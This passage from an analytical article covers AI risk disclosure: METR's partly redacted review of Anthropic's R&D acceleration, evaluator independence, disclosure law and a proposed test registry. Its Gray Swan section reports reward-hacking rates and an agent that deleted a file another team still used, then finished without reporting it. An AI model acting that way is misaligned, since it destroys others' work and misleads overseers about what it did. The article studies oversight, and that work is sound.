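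Brinsa reports that this access exceeded METR's expectations. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests, so METR could not promise readers that it had seen all the relevant evidence. METR also did not ask to try out the unreleased models, and it did not do so.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with such a notice. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

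METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with the estimate, which the AI 2027 forecasters used. The public part of the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the analysis.

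| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, with other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including the redacted evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

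The choice of models affects the result too. Mowshowitz notes that an estimate in an earlier Anthropic system card was about 1.7, and that adding newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. Someone who looked only at released models could have argued that one model was an unusually large step and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

The factor of two in Anthropic's August report compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI, whereas the doubling in METR's estimate compared the pace in October with an earlier period. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If so, the pace would have risen only from 1 to 1.2 without AI's added help, and AI multiplied it by about 1.7 (2 / 1.2), plus whatever help it was already giving in the earlier period. METR's headline figure therefore doesn't contradict what Anthropic told the public in August. The private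 report contains the stronger evidence of understatement.

### Reasons for the redactions

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

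This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because if rapid acceleration is dangerous, publishing instructions for it would make the danger worse. But it also applies to almost any strong evidence on the question, since data that explains why Anthropic's research sped up is also what a rival would most want to copy. A company that applies this rule consistently will tend to remove the most useful evidence first.

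METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers would have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". A year earlier, METR (2025) had been more satisfied with an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, finding the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

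A redaction notice is still much better than a silent omission. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February risk report contained no redactions for METR to comment on, but it summarised internal tests and monitoring that the public couldn't see. A reader could easily have thought that report was more open than the August one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the amount of bad news in the August report, but only on the assumption that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

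The published data makes some acceleration likely but doesn't establish how large it is, since reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The case for "about twice" depends on trusting people who saw more of the data. McCandlish largely agreed with them, which helps, but his agreement isn't independent evidence because both sides looked at the same data. The hidden evidence may not point to faster progress, either. Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting at a stronger case than it could publish, but METR warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

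Outsiders could check the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see the full report, and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

### How independent are the reviewers?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started receiving this access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The update also said that evaluators should not hold equity in Anthropic.

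Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with banks because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

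METR doesn't depend on Anthropic for money. In August, METR announced on its *Updates* page that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It has also criticised Anthropic repeatedly. It published its harsh review of the February report in May, and Anthropic still gave it extensive access in August. This is some evidence that an evaluator can criticise Anthropic without losing access, but it isn't conclusive, because readers never see the criticisms that evaluators soften or leave out.

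The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to set minimum conditions for evaluator independence in a standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore meet the standard while hoping to be hired by the company under review. Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard can't stop a company from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation.

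### The same scenarios for every model

An evaluator doesn't need a developer's permission to test a model that is already on sale. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched a public record of its safety tests. Its researchers write the tests, run them on new models and promise to "publish every result", according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. They keep the test questions private so that they stay out of training data.

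One of the 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, or getting credit for a task by cheating. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

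| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The gap between the first two models could therefore come from a single scenario, but the gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large for that.

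No developer could have improved this table by choosing a favourable test or withholding a bad score. Google's two models in the table have very different results, and a company writing its own report could have mentioned only the better one. Gray Swan makes the choices instead, including which scenarios to include and what counts as cheating. Its tracker has reports on 78 models but reward-hacking scores for only 20, and it lists 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra but eight for Gemini 4 Neon. Readers can at least see these gaps, because every benchmark page gives the number of models Gray Swan measured.

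Gray Swan's table can't replace METR's work at Anthropic, because an outside tester who uses only public models can't find out what an unreleased model can do or how much it is speeding up the company's research.

### What the law requires

California and the European Union require or encourage reports on the risks of advanced models, but neither requires a developer to disclose every test it runs.

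California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of the risk assessments they made under that framework, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

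The developer writes the framework and the summaries, so it still makes most of the choices that allow selective disclosure. The ban on misleading statements could cover a very one-sided summary, but the exception for statements made in good faith would make many cases hard to win. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", for example, would be hard to challenge because it matched the company's central estimate.

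SB 53 is more useful on redactions and timing. A company may remove trade secrets or information whose release would endanger security, but it must keep the original for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material it removed and why. A court or regulator could then compare the two versions. The largest developers must also send a state office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, so officials may learn about an unreleased model before the public does.

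The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, calls for more detail. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose large-scale risks. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding those risks, describe how the company tried to bring out the model's abilities, and compare scores across versions of the model. It must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

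Random samples are a good defence against selective disclosure, since a company that follows the rule can't pick its five most reassuring transcripts. But the company decides which evaluations are relevant and draws the samples itself. The public also sees much less than the AI Office, because signatories have to publish only a summary, with sensitive details removed, and only if publication is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks.

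### Registering evaluations in advance

A registry for AI evaluations would work much like clinical trial registries. Before testing a model, the developer would file a public entry that identified the model version, the test, the number of attempts and the result that would trigger stronger safeguards. The developer would later add the results or explain their absence. If it registered twelve tests and its system card described nine, anyone could see which three were missing and ask about them.

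A registry could also have narrowed the dispute over Anthropic's threshold. The company could have stated beforehand which indicator it would use, which internal models it would include and what value would count as crossing the threshold. A score of 1.97 against a registered limit of 2 would still have passed, but readers would have known how close it was.

A reporting standard is a more modest remedy, because it makes published test results easier to interpret but doesn't reveal tests that the developer left out. Under STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in 2025 for tests of chemical and biological risk, developers would specify the model version and explain how they tried to bring out its abilities.

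The most obvious objection to a registry is that some entries need to stay secret. A detailed entry about a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and even a harmless entry could reveal a company's plans to its rivals. The developer could publish a hash of the full entry, a test number and a date for releasing the entry, so readers would know how many tests to expect. According to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur, METR's 2025 proposals on company disclosure include sharing material that should never become public only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

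AI tests also change much faster than clinical trials. Developers test models automatically throughout training, so requiring an entry for every run would fill a registry with trivial entries. The registry could instead cover only the tests that a company uses to decide whether a model is safe to release or use internally, and let the company amend an entry as long as the old version stays public. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A company could therefore register a poor test, follow the plan exactly and learn very little. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants companies to publish the evidence itself so that researchers can develop better standards.

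A developer might also train its model to pass an announced test. Cotra warns that it is already hard to tell whether good scores on alignment benchmarks reflect anything more than such training. The registry could list the test's subject and scoring rule while an outside evaluator kept the questions private, as Gray Swan does. This protection weakens with use, because the evaluator usually has to send the questions through the developer's service, where the developer could record them. Using new questions each round would help, but it would make scores harder to compare over time.

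Compulsory disclosure could discourage companies from looking for problems, a risk METR acknowledges in its proposals, according to PulseAugur. A company that must publish every alarming result may prefer to run fewer tests, and its registry record would then be complete but uninformative. Regulators could counter this by requiring a minimum set of tests for every advanced model, as long as the companies don't choose the set.
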